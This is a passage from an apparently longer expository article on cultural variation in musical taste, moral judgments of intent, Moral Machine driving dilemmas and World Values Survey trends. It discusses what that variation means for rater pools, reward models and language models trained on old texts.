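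Failing to detect a preference in the less integrated group also does not show that it has none. McPherson-McNato and colleagues calculated that the data for intervals were about four times as likely if this group had no preference as if it had one. The data for chords were only about 1.6 times as likely, which is very weak evidence that the group has no preference.

The result for harmonic tones is much stronger, since the two groups clearly differed. These were single notes whose harmonics the researchers had either left in place or shifted out of tune, so the test isolates the property that many theories treat as the basis of consonance. However, in a 2018 pilot with 99 villagers, which used an earlier 11-question index, neither group preferred harmonic tones. The pilot did show the same pattern for intervals and chords, and the difference between the groups for intervals was again not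 significant. McPherson-McNato and colleagues are more confident in their findings because all three tests in the main study gave results in the same direction. That is reasonable, but the pilot did not show the harmonic-tone result, which is the clearest of the three.

Results from four other groups strengthen the case: 26 Tsimane' who had moved to the town of San Borja, 42 other residents of the town, 28 people in Santa Cruz (Bolivia's largest city), and 32 people in Boston. All four groups significantly preferred consonance. The preference was modest in both San Borja groups and larger in Santa Cruz and Boston, which had similar results. These differences were bigger than the one between the two groups of villagers.

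### Exposure and the pace of change

These results do not prove that hearing Western music causes the preference. Villagers with high scores also have more schooling and speak more Spanish, and people who move to town may differ from those who stay. The researchers got similar results whether they split the villagers using only the musical and religious questions or only the economic ones, so they could not isolate the influence of music. The difference probably does not come from a general habit of giving stronger answers, because the two groups disliked roughness equally. Other evidence points to exposure. McBride cites experiments in which people came to like musical material more after hearing it repeatedly, and Western children's preference for consonance grows with age.

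The preference may be spreading quickly. Mara, one of the four villages, got solar panels and phone service between 2019 and 2021. The 2015 experiments found no preference among Tsimane' from several villages near San Borja, including Manguito. Three years later, the pilot found one among the more integrated villagers of Manguito and five other places. A shift within a few years is plausible, but nobody has observed it directly. The 2015 analysis included only people without radios, and nobody has tested the same individuals twice. Such a shift would be fast compared with the changes in moral values and taste in painting that historians and survey researchers have recorded over decades.

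McPherson-McNato and colleagues warn that globalisation could lead researchers to overestimate how much is universal. If they had first visited the Tsimane' after every village had phones and hymns, they might have found a preference for consonance everywhere and mistaken it for part of human nature.

### Larger samples of listeners

The Tsimane' are an extreme case, and comparisons between countries give more mixed results. *Visual and Auditory Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures* (Lee, Van Geert and colleagues, 2025) covers 401,403 judgments of shapes, colours, harmonies and melodies by 4,835 people in ten countries. McBride reports that the countries' average ratings of musical intervals correlated at about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.93 between Germany and the United States and 0.88 between Poland and Turkey, which do not share a musical history. Between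 Mexico and India it was about zero. Some of that disagreement may be noise, because random halves of the participants from one country did not agree closely either.

Yurdum, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural invariance in music-evoked emotions*, asked 124,394 people in 189 countries what they felt while listening to short song excerpts. Some excerpts came from Western popular songs and others from unfamiliar songs, mostly from small-scale societies. Differences between people within a country accounted for at least ten times as much variation as differences between countries for the popular songs, and at least 27 times as much for the unfamiliar ones. This comparison uses each person's average across songs, so it partly reflects how strongly people respond in general. Countries also mostly agreed on which songs felt pleasant or exciting, which is a more direct measure of cultural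 similarity.

These findings are compatible with the Tsimane' results because Yurdum and colleagues asked about emotion rather than liking, and whole songs differ in speed, loudness and voice as well as harmony. Their participants also took part online in English, so very few can have had as little contact with Western music as the people of Santa Maria.

The same is true of people who rate outputs for AI developers. If a developer asked raters in Boston and Santa Cruz to compare short pieces of generated music, both groups would probably favour consonant harmony, and a reward model fitted to their choices would score it highly. Their agreement would not show that the taste is universal, because both groups may have learned it from the same music. The model might also give low scores to good sutartinės. Adding raters from more cities might not correct this if few of them knew the style.

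## Intent and accident in the moral judgments of ten societies

Raters who compare chatbot responses often have to judge harm. Almost everyone agrees that hurting people is bad, but people may disagree about how much intent matters. American and European courts punish deliberate killing more severely than accidental killing, and psychologists have often found that ordinary Americans and Europeans draw the same distinction. Many assumed that people everywhere do, and Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues tested that assumption in ten societies in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (2016).

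The 322 participants came from two Western communities, Los Angeles and the Ukrainian mountain village of Storozhnitsa, and from eight small-scale societies. Two of these societies, the Himba and the Tsimane', also took part in the research on illusions and music. The other six were the Hadza of Tanzania, the Martu of Australia, the Shuar of Ecuador, the Karo Batak of Indonesia, the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea and the villagers of Yasawa Island in Fiji.

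Each participant heard four short stories. In one, a man hit someone in the face. In another, he put insecticide in the village well. In the third, he took someone else's bag, and in the fourth, he ate food that his community disapproves of, such as dog in Los Angeles or snake among the Hadza. Each story had four versions, in which the man acted deliberately, acted by accident, had a motive, or had a reason not to act. Participants heard each story once and each version once. Ratings differed about as much between deliberate and accidental acts as between acts with and without a motive, so Barrett and colleagues combined the four versions into two, high intent and low intent.

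After each story, participants rated how good or bad the act was, whether the man deserved reward or punishment, and whether other people would think well or badly of him. All three ratings used a five-point scale, coded from −2 (very good) to +2 (very bad). The researchers also asked whether the man had acted on purpose and how the act had affected the victim.

In a second set of stories, one man always hit another, but the circumstances varied. In one version he was defending himself, in another he was clearing his way to a bucket to put out a fire, and in a third he had a history of mental illness. In the fourth he thought he was breaking up a fight, but the people were only playing. In the last he believed that hitting weak people is good because it toughens them.

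### The story of the bag

Rebecca Saxe, a neuroscientist at MIT, retold the theft story in *Moral status of accidents*, a commentary published alongside the study. Bob loses his bag in both versions. In the deliberate version, Alex notices where Bob has put the bag and takes it. In the accidental version, Alex takes Bob's bag when he means to pick up his own, which looks very similar.

People in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa thought the deliberate theft was very bad but did not condemn the mistake. The Himba thought the mistake was almost as bad as the theft, and the Sursurunga wanted the same punishment for both. On Yasawa, intent made no difference to the ratings of the theft, the punch or the poisoned well.

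Curtin, Barrett and colleagues (2020), in *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, later reanalysed the data and measured how much more harshly people judged high-intent acts than low-intent acts across all four stories. The gap was 1.80 standard deviations in Storozhnitsa, 1.35 in Los Angeles, 0.85 among the Sursurunga and 0.08 on Yasawa, the only one of these four societies that came close to ignoring intent. Curtin and colleagues wrote that both the Sursurunga and the Yasawans judged the two kinds of act "similarly harshly", but psychologists would normally call 0.85 a large effect.

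Across all ten societies, high intent multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by about 5. If half the participants rated a low-intent act as at least "bad", about 83% would give the same act such a rating when intent was high. The factor was 20 for the bag, 7 for the well and only 1.5 for the food. The effect of intent also varied most between societies for the bag, and least for the food. That may be because people in most of these societies did not think eating the food was very wrong.

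Fieldwork in remote villages yields much smaller samples than online surveys of moral dilemmas, which can reach millions of people. The study had 66 participants from Yasawa and an average of 28 from each of the other nine societies. Each person heard only one version of the bag story, so in a typical society about 14 people judged a high-intent theft and about 14 judged a low-intent one. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than any one society's result for a single story.

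### Excuses that worked everywhere

Self-defence and the need to put out a fire greatly softened judgments in all nine societies where researchers asked about them, including Yasawa. People in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa even praised the man who defended himself. Barrett and colleagues wrote that this softening occurred in every society, but according to Curtin and colleagues, nobody collected these ratings from the Himba. None of the nine excused the man who sincerely believed in toughening up the weak. Mental illness and an honest mistake were strong excuses in the two Western communities but no excuse on Yasawa.

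Saxe pointed out that even Yasawans must have considered what the man in each story knew. Both men hit an innocent person for nothing, one because someone else puts out the fire before he gets there, and the other because he mistakes a play-fight for a real one. Someone who looked only at the injury would have no reason to judge them differently. Yet in nearly every society except Los Angeles, people judged the man who misread the play-fight much more harshly. Saxe suggested that he should have realised the fight wasn't real, while the man in the fire story could hardly have known that someone else would put it out.

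Barrett and colleagues concluded that intentions and other reasons for acting play some part in moral judgment in every society. They rejected the stronger claim that people everywhere consider these reasons in most moral judgments, especially judgments about harm.

### Sperber's objections

Dan Sperber, who had earlier raised similar doubts about economic games, thought the study showed very little. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, a Cognition and Culture blog post, he doubted that words such as "bad", "on purpose" and "punishment" are close enough in meaning across cultures for researchers to compare the numbers. He also noticed that the Yasawans had given nearly every act the same mild rating. Perhaps they thought pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to answer.

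The bag story raised a further problem because the two men in it are strangers. Nearly everyone on Yasawa knows everyone else, and villagers find it more acceptable to steal from a tourist resort than from a neighbour. Sperber would have preferred fieldworkers to first find out how each society talks about accidents and blame, and then design experiments to fit.

Replying in the comments, Clark Barrett conceded that different interpretations of the stories might explain some or even all of the variation, and said that the study was meant to measure differences before anyone tried to explain them. But experienced fieldworkers had helped to write the stories and had checked the translations. He also observed that people may call something bad without judging it morally, as with a piece of tuna, but they won't want it punished. In the study, ratings of badness, punishment and reputation rose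 and fell together, as they should if people were making moral judgments.

The study's design is a better defence than either of these points. It mainly compares two versions of the same story in the same language. If the Sursurunga word for "bad" is milder than the English one, it is milder in both versions. A translation problem could easily raise one society's ratings overall, but it would less easily make intent matter in one society and not in another. A habit of pointing to the middle of the scale could hide a real difference, but the Yasawans did not always point there, since they excused self-defence and the man fighting the fire. They could also tell the accidents from the deliberate acts when the researchers asked. This doesn't answer the objection about strangers, however, because if Yasawans did not much mind the theft, intent could make little difference to how they judged it.

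Combining the three ratings may also have hidden effects of intent among Yasawans. For *Cultural variation in the mitigation of moral judgments*, the Cognition and Culture post that prompted Sperber's, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier looked through the study's supplement. He found that Yasawans tended to rate high-intent acts as worse and more deserving of punishment, but expected low-intent acts to do more damage to a man's reputation. These effects would partly cancel out in a combined score.

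### Norms against guessing at other minds

In parts of the Pacific, people consider it impossible or improper to say what someone else is thinking. Anthropologists call this norm opacity of mind. In *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, McNamara, Willard and colleagues (2019) investigated whether the norm explains the Yasawa results. They compared 151 Yasawans with 219 Indo-Fijians (Fijians of Indian descent) and 561 Americans and Canadians. Both Fijian groups put great weight on family ties and social rank, but only the Yasawans have the norm. The new stories included failed attempts, in which someone means harm but causes none.

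The table shows how much more severely each group judged failed attempts and successful deliberate harm than accidents, in points on a five-point scale. A negative number means the group judged the accident more severely.

| Compared with an accident | Yasawans | Indo-Fijians | North Americans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failed attempt: how bad | −0.20 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Failed attempt: how much punishment | −0.15 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
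| Deliberate harm: how bad | 0.29 | 1.36 | 0.66 |
| Deliberate harm: how much punishment | 0.39 | 1.18 | 0.40 |

Only the Yasawans judged an accident worse than a failed attempt, which fits the idea that they give more weight to outcomes. They still took intent into account, since they judged deliberate harm more severely than either. The most surprising result is in the last row, where Yasawans distinguished between deliberate and accidental harm about as much as North Americans did but wanted roughly 0.7 points more punishment for both. McNamara and colleagues caution that differences between groups may partly reflect how people use the scale. The Indo-Fijians drew the sharpest distinction, which is hard to reconcile with a simple contrast between individualist Westerners and everyone else.

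The groups also understood the accidents differently. Yasawans rated them as less intentional than the deliberate acts, but still near the midpoint between "on purpose" and "by accident". The other groups' ratings were more than a point closer to "by accident". McNamara and colleagues suggest that Yasawans may doubt that people really have accidents, since they believe sorcery can cause illness and death. Someone who suspects a hidden motive might punish an "accident" for the same reason an American punishes a deliberate act. In that case, part of the gap would come from how people interpret the story rather than from what they value.

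In a second experiment, 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students judged stories after listing either thoughts or actions that God would or would not want from people. Yasawans who had listed thoughts judged failed attempts more harshly than accidents, as the other groups had done without a reminder. Curtin and colleagues infer that Yasawans don't normally think about intentions, since a reminder should make no difference to people who already consider them privately. The question about thoughts may instead have made it seem more acceptable to take them into account openly.

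A society can have a norm against discussing other people's thoughts and still be interested in those thoughts. In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) describe Alan Rumsey's fieldwork with the Ku Waru of highland Papua New Guinea, who hold that only God can know why a person did something. Ku Waru parents and children mention lying and deceit much more often than North American parents and children do in comparable conversations. Rumsey thinks the norm serves as a warning not to trust what people say about their own motives.

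### Kinship and the duty to be careful

Curtin and colleagues explain the differences by kinship. Suppose a man from one clan kills a man from another. Both clans may agree that he did it, but his relatives will insist it was an accident and the victim's relatives will insist it was murder. If everyone in the region belongs to one side or the other, there is nobody impartial to decide. The clans can avoid this dispute by following a rule that only the death counts. In societies with weaker family ties, people choose their friends and partners more freely, so they gain more from working out what others intend.

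The ten societies fit this account, as intent mattered less where clans, cousin marriage and shared family land were more common. But ten societies are very few for a correlation, and they differ in many other ways. Curtin and colleagues also searched an archive of ethnographies for strict liability, the rule that people are responsible for harm regardless of intent. Of the 38 societies with enough information, 16 clearly had such a rule, mostly for killings. The researchers could not distinguish the link between strict liability and kinship from chance.

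Barrett and Saxe argue against ranking whole societies by how much they care about intentions. In the 2016 data, the effect of intent varied about as much from story to story as from society to society. Americans also ignore intent in some cases. A driver who didn't notice the speed limit still gets a fine, and the owner of a wild animal is liable if it hurts someone. Barrett and Saxe suggest that people often disagree about how careful someone ought to have been. Where water is scarce, putting any substance in a shared well may seem so dangerous that believing it was safe is no excuse. A villager and a Californian could then both forgive reasonable mistakes but disagree about whether this mistake was reasonable.

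### Careless and malicious acts in a rating task

Suppose a user tells a chatbot about the poisoned well and asks what the village should do with the man, who thought the insecticide was harmless. Response X says he made an honest mistake and should not be punished. Response Y says he had a duty to check and should be punished. Raters who agree about how terrible the poisoning was could still choose different responses. A reward model fitted to choices from Los Angeles would probably favour X. Asking the raters how bad it is to poison a well would not reveal this disagreement.

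Online raters probably disagree less sharply than people in Yasawa and Los Angeles, but their differences may still matter, since earlier research found that people in Japan gave intentions less weight than Americans did. Recording each rater's country would not always reveal such differences. A dataset that listed both of McNamara's Fijian groups as "Fiji" would combine the people who gave intent the least weight with those who gave it the most.

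The wording of the question also matters. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people judge how wrong an act is mainly by what the person intended and believed, but give more weight to the outcome when they assign blame or punishment. They also judge unintended harm more severely if they think the person was negligent. Two raters with the same values might therefore score a careless act differently for "badness" if one is thinking about wrongness and the other about punishment. To find out why raters differ, a developer could ask how much harm the act did, whether the person meant it, and how careful the person should have been. If raters agree on all three and still score the act differently, they disagree about how much intent should count.

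## The Moral Machine survey of driving dilemmas

The Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016, asked visitors what a driverless car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

Each visitor saw two pictures of a car whose brakes had failed. In one it stayed on course and killed one group, and in the other it swerved and killed another. The visitor clicked on the outcome they thought was better. Each group had between one and five members, drawn from 20 types of character including a baby in a stroller, a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a cat.

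The survey presented dilemmas in sets of 13. Each set had two dilemmas for each of six attributes: age, gender, fitness, social status, species (human or pet) and the number of lives. The remaining dilemma was completely random. The software also chose at random which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

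### Separating one attribute from the others

A choice between a girl and an old man may also be a choice between someone crossing on red and someone crossing on green, so a single answer doesn't show what mattered to the visitor. Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, which separates the effects of the attributes by averaging answers over many randomised dilemmas. Suppose visitors see only the two kinds of dilemma in this table and give the answers shown (the figures are made up).

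| Dilemma | Spare the young | Spare the old |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Young cross on green, old on red | 90% | 10% |
| Young cross on red, old on green | 60% | 40% |

Both rows are equally common because the software assigns the lights at random. On average, visitors spare the young 75% of the time and the old 25%, so the effect of age is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. In the same answers, visitors spare the group crossing on green 90% of the time in the first row and 40% in the second. That averages 65%, compared with 35% for the group crossing on red, so the effect of the law is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. If the young had always crossed on green, the researchers would have had only the first row and could not have separated the two effects.

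The effect of age was 0.49, which means that visitors spared the younger characters about three times in four. This average does not show how visitors differed, because it could arise if everyone favored the young to the same degree, or if about half the visitors always spared the young and the rest ignored age.

### Preferences that most countries share

The effects for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer were even larger than the effect for age. Awad and colleagues suggest these three preferences as a starting point for rules that many countries could accept. Visitors had moderate preferences for sparing pedestrians who cross legally and people of high status. They had weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people, and pedestrians over passengers, and for letting the car stay on course. In comparisons of single characters, a girl's chance of being spared was 0.15 higher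 than an ordinary adult's, and a criminal's chance was lower than a dog's.

Nearly 493,000 visitors also answered questions about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. None of these traits reversed any of the nine preferences, and none changed an effect by as much as 0.1. Men, for example, still favoured sparing female characters, but slightly less strongly than women did.

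### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 participants. They put the nine effects on a common scale and used an algorithm to group countries with similar patterns. It produced three clusters that broadly match the zones of the Inglehart–Welzel map:

- **Western:** North America and many European countries.
- **Eastern:** Confucian countries such as Japan, together with Islamic ones such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
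- **Southern:** Latin America, along with France and some territories with French influence.

The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Southern participants also favoured women and fit people more strongly than others did, but their preference for humans over pets was weaker. The clusters barely differed in their preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers or people who were crossing legally. The same clusters appeared among visitors who saw only the pictures and not the written descriptions, so translation probably doesn't explain them.

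These contrasts are smaller than they sound, because the common scale measures each country against the spread between countries. In Awad and colleagues' charts, the effect of age lies between roughly 0.4 and 0.6 in most countries, so visitors spared the young about 70% of the time in a country near the bottom of that range and about 80% near the top. Two random answers from the first country would disagree 42% of the time, two from the second 32%, and one from each 38%. On this question, knowing someone's country does little to help predict which group they would save.

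A rescaled score can mislead in the same way. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) give Japan a score of 0.00 and the United States 0.68 for the preference to spare more lives. The zero means that Japan's preference was the weakest among 117 countries, but Japanese participants still preferred to save the larger group, as did participants in every other country.

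### Correlations with institutions

The differences between countries correlated with other national characteristics. Participants in countries with a wider gap between rich and poor favoured high-status characters more strongly (a correlation of 0.41 across 98 countries). Those in richer countries and in countries with stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare people who crossed illegally, with correlations of about 0.3. Participants in more individualist countries more strongly preferred saving more lives and saving the young. The preference for sparing women was stronger in countries where women had better health and survival relative to men.

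Awad and colleagues suggest that people who see rules broken without consequence may become more tolerant of jaywalkers, but they don't claim to have found the cause of any of these patterns. Neighbouring countries share religion, law and history, so 98 countries provide much less evidence than 98 independent cases. The individualism scores come from Hofstede, whose figures have the weaknesses described earlier. The correlations are better evidence that the answers were not just noise, because countries with similar answers to the World Values Survey also tended to have similar answers about the car.

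### Who took part

People came to the site because they had heard about it and wanted to try it. Most of those who completed the questionnaire were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. To check how much this mattered in the United States, Awad and colleagues weighted the American responses to match census figures for age, gender, income and education. Only the small preference between sparing pedestrians and sparing passengers changed noticeably.

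This check is reassuring about Americans, but it cannot correct for traits the questionnaire missed, such as an interest in driverless cars. It also doesn't show that the sample was adequate in countries where few people were online. Participants per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. If 101 people each completed one set of 13 dilemmas, they would answer about 200 dilemmas about age, and chance could move the estimated effect by about 0.12 in either direction. That is more than half the range across most countries. The clusters are therefore more reliable than the position of any small country within them. Awad and colleagues advised policymakers not to treat the results as definitive about what societies want.

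### An option to treat people equally

Visitors could not ask the car to ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested the effect of allowing this. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and United Kingdom to two versions of a survey. One version forced a choice, such as killing men to save women or the reverse, and largely reproduced the Moral Machine's results. The other added the option of treating both groups equally. When forced to choose, 87.7% saved the women. With the extra option, 97.9% chose to treat men and women equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more lives.

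In a second survey, the extra option explicitly stated that the car would decide whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted it to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted it to favour people who obeyed the law. In a third survey, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, to one that also considered who the people were.

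Awad and colleagues responded in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020). They pointed out that the equal-treatment option in the first survey didn't contain the word "kill", which made it sound more attractive than the others. When the second survey used franker wording, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. They also published new data from 585,531 Moral Machine visitors who had set a slider for each attribute, where the middle position meant that the attribute should not count. Most still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. The middle was the most common position for gender, fitness and status, although the same visitors had tended to save high-status characters in the dilemmas.

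The sliders started at an estimate of each visitor's preferences based on their earlier answers, which may have kept some people from moving them to the middle. Even so, the two teams agree about status and gender more than their exchange suggests, and they disagree mainly about age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally. If 80% of Moral Machine visitors had ignored age, the effect could not have exceeded 0.20, even if everyone else always saved the young. The measured effect was 0.49. Many people apparently want a car to ignore age but still save the child when they have to pick someone.

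Bigman and Gray tested only two Western countries, so their results don't show whether people in the Eastern or Southern cluster would choose equality as often, but they do show how much a forced choice can leave out. Raters who choose between two candidate responses can face the same restriction. If both responses rank people by status, a reward model fitted to the choice can't learn that the rater objected to both.

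### Turning the votes into a rule

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used Moral Machine votes to make decisions. They fitted a model to each visitor's choices, using 18.25 million comparisons from 1.3 million visitors. Each model had a weight for each feature of an outcome, such as the number of children who survive. They then averaged the weights into one model of society. In a crash, the car would add up the weights for each possible outcome and choose the outcome with the highest total.

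Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, for models of this kind, the outcome with the highest average score would win or tie under most common voting rules. The choice of voting rule therefore matters little once society has a single model. They intended the system only as a last resort, for cases where no technical measure could avoid the crash and no relevant legal rule settled what to do. They supported it by citing the argument that pooling many people's views cancels out individual moral mistakes.

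Pooling people's answers does not cancel mistakes that most of them share. Bigman and Gray give the example of a survey that forced people to choose between Black and white victims. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but this would not mean people wanted racist cars. The Moral Machine's preference for high-status characters looks like a real case, since the same visitors rejected it when they had the option. The law may also forbid what voters prefer. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. That rule would exclude one of the three strongest preferences in the data.

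Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, object to the averaging itself. They consider a majority and a minority, with everyone in each group sharing the same preferences, and calculate how often the minority wins when the groups disagree. The minority's share of wins is always smaller than its share of the population, and the gap widens as the groups disagree more. Under their formula, a minority of 30% wins about 26% of disputes if the groups disagree about half of all choices, and about 13% if they disagree about five in six. The majority can also exaggerate its preferences to cancel the minority's influence. Whenever the two groups' strategies settle into a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute.

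Real groups are less uniform, but the calculation shows a weakness of a single averaged model that also matters for reward models. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests an alternative on the Moral Machine data. It keeps people's models separate and has the models vote under rules designed to give minorities a proportional say over a series of decisions.

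### Language models and the same dilemmas

Researchers now use the Moral Machine's results to test language models. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues wrote 460 dilemmas in English, translated them into 107 languages and gave them to 19 models. They summarised each model's answers as six percentages, such as how often it spared the young, and measured their distance from the human percentages on a scale from 0 to 2.45. Only three models, all from Meta's Llama 3 family, scored below 0.6, the score a model would get if it differed from people by about 24 percentage points on every attribute. GPT-4o mini, which scored worst, tended to make the same choice almost every time, while people were divided.

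The answers also changed with the language, but models did no worse in languages with few speakers. Llama 3.1 70B was closer to human answers in Chinese (0.38) than in English (0.58) or Spanish (0.68). Language is only a rough substitute for country, because a user writing in English could be in London or Lagos. Many models also tended to avoid answering, especially when the dilemma involved gender. Jin and colleagues made them choose by writing the start of the answer for them. This repeats the restriction Bigman and Gray criticised, since refusing to choose between men and women may be closer to what people want than either choice.

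Larger models tend to come closer to the average human answers, according to *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025), which tested 52 models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports steady improvement with size. But a model that matches the world average may still give every country the same answer. Ng and Kasneci tested for this by giving four models dilemmas about whom a robot should help first, in English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. The models chose the larger group so consistently that differences between countries often disappeared. They followed national differences nearly twice as well in English and Spanish as in Chinese and Japanese.

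In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report the most direct recent test of whether a model can adapt to each country. They gave seven models with public weights Jin's dilemmas for 20 countries, in each country's language. Adding a paragraph about the country's values barely changed the answers. Four descriptions based on the World Values Survey worked better: a young, a middle-aged and an older person from the country, and the population as a whole. The model answered once under each description, and a program combined the results, giving less weight to fine adjustments it could not reproduce. The program also pulled each answer towards the model's earlier answers for that country.

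This reduced the distance from human answers by 10% to 24% for six of the models and by 3% for the smallest. A model with 14 billion parameters ended up closer to people's answers than one with 70 billion. At least three quarters of the original gap remained in every model. Closing it completely would also have a drawback, because a model that matched a country's results exactly would save executives over homeless people as often as that country's visitors did, even though the most common answer on the sliders was to treat the two equally.

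## Changing values over four decades, and models trained on old texts

Every preference dataset comes from a particular time and place. If a country's values change, a reward model fitted to old choices gradually stops matching the preferences of the people who live there. The musical taste of some Tsimane' villagers may have shifted within a few years. The World Values Survey is the best record of how moral values change.

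Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used the survey to test whether countries' values are becoming more alike. Some scholars had predicted that trade, technology and rising wealth would spread the values of Western democracies everywhere, while others expected differences to persist or grow. The study used 40 questions about values that the survey had asked in all seven of its rounds, and analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022.

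### Countries moving apart

The researchers put every question on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged each country's answers in each wave. They then measured divergence in two ways. For each question, they took the standard deviation of the country averages, which grows as those averages spread out. For each country, they took the average distance from the world median across all 40 questions.

Countries diverged on 27 of the 40 questions. The seven on which they diverged most were about the importance of obedience in children and whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion can be justified. All seven concern how far individuals may depart from what their group expects. Between the first wave and the last, the spread of country averages grew by 141% for homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for obedience.

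Australia and Pakistan show how this happened. For divorce, 0 means never justifiable and 1 means always justifiable.

| Question | Australia, first survey | Australia, latest | Pakistan, first survey | Pakistan, latest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obedience is an important quality in a child | 39% | 18% | 32% | 49% |
| Divorce is justifiable | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The gap between Australia and Pakistan on obedience grew from 7 percentage points to 31. Even so, an Australian and a Pakistani picked at random from the latest surveys would disagree about obedience 49% of the time, about as often as two Pakistanis would (50%). The bigger change was within Australia, where the chance that two people disagree fell from 48% to 30%.

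These two countries moved in opposite directions on obedience, which was unusual. On the seven questions where countries diverged most, average support for individual freedom rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas and stayed roughly level in Asia and Africa. This is compatible with the World Values Survey's own report that countries' relative positions have been stable, because countries can stay in the same order while the distances between them grow.

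Across all 40 questions the divergence was small. On a scale of 0 to 1, a country's average distance from the world median grew by about 0.003 per wave, or roughly 0.02 over the whole period. The large percentages for single questions also need some caution, because the survey covered far fewer countries in its first wave than in its last. To check whether the changing list of countries had produced the result, Jackson and Medvedev repeated the analysis on 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries moved apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, but not measurably after that.

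### Wealth, neighbours and reversals

Richer countries tended to have more distinctive values, but this link was clear in Europe and absent in Asia and Africa. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. Over the same period, the average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, which widened the gap between them by half.

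Jackson and Medvedev found that values in neighbouring countries converged while values across the world as a whole diverged. They placed the countries on a two-dimensional chart of values and tested what predicted the distance between each pair. Similar wealth was the strongest predictor over the whole period, but the effect of geographic closeness more than doubled, from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the last. South Korea and Singapore, for example, ended up closer together on the chart than New Zealand and the Netherlands. The evidence for regional convergence is weaker than the evidence for global divergence. The 0.16 figure comes from only 11 countries, and the effect of closeness could grow if neighbours' values stayed the same while those of distant countries moved apart.

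In a newer analysis, *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) found a mostly similar pattern but less regular paths. They followed 40 countries on the survey's two axes from about 1999 to 2023. Nearly all ended up further towards secular and self-expression values, but they moved at very different speeds. Ten, including Canada, Germany and Turkey, moved steadily in one direction, and four barely moved. Six (India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe) turned back sharply at some point. The researchers could not confidently classify the paths of the other 20. A forecast that extended each country's recent trend would therefore have been wrong for several countries.

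### Models with a cutoff date

No surveys of this kind exist from before the 20th century. To study earlier attitudes, some researchers have built vintage language models, which are trained only on text written before a chosen date. An ordinary model is also trained on text about later events, and no prompt can reliably keep that information from affecting its answers. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

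| Model | Released | Parameters | Training text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranke-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens, with versions that stop at dates from 1913 to 1946 |
| talkie | April 2026 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 |
| TypewriterLM | June 2026 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913 |

Economic historians and other researchers in Zurich made Ranke-4B. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth write that models trained on old texts reproduce the beliefs and moral judgments of their period more reliably than modern models do. For talkie, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford collected books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They stopped at 1930 because works up to then are out of copyright in the United States. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues made TypewriterLM (*A Language Model from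 1913*, 2026). Other groups have built models of older Polish (*Wieszcz-XIX*, 2026) and Classical Chinese (*Lüshi-1840*, 2026).

Keeping later knowledge out of a model trained on old texts is difficult, because a library may record the wrong date for a book or an editor may have added a modern introduction to an old one. Levine and colleagues filtered their text for anachronisms, but talkie can still give some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

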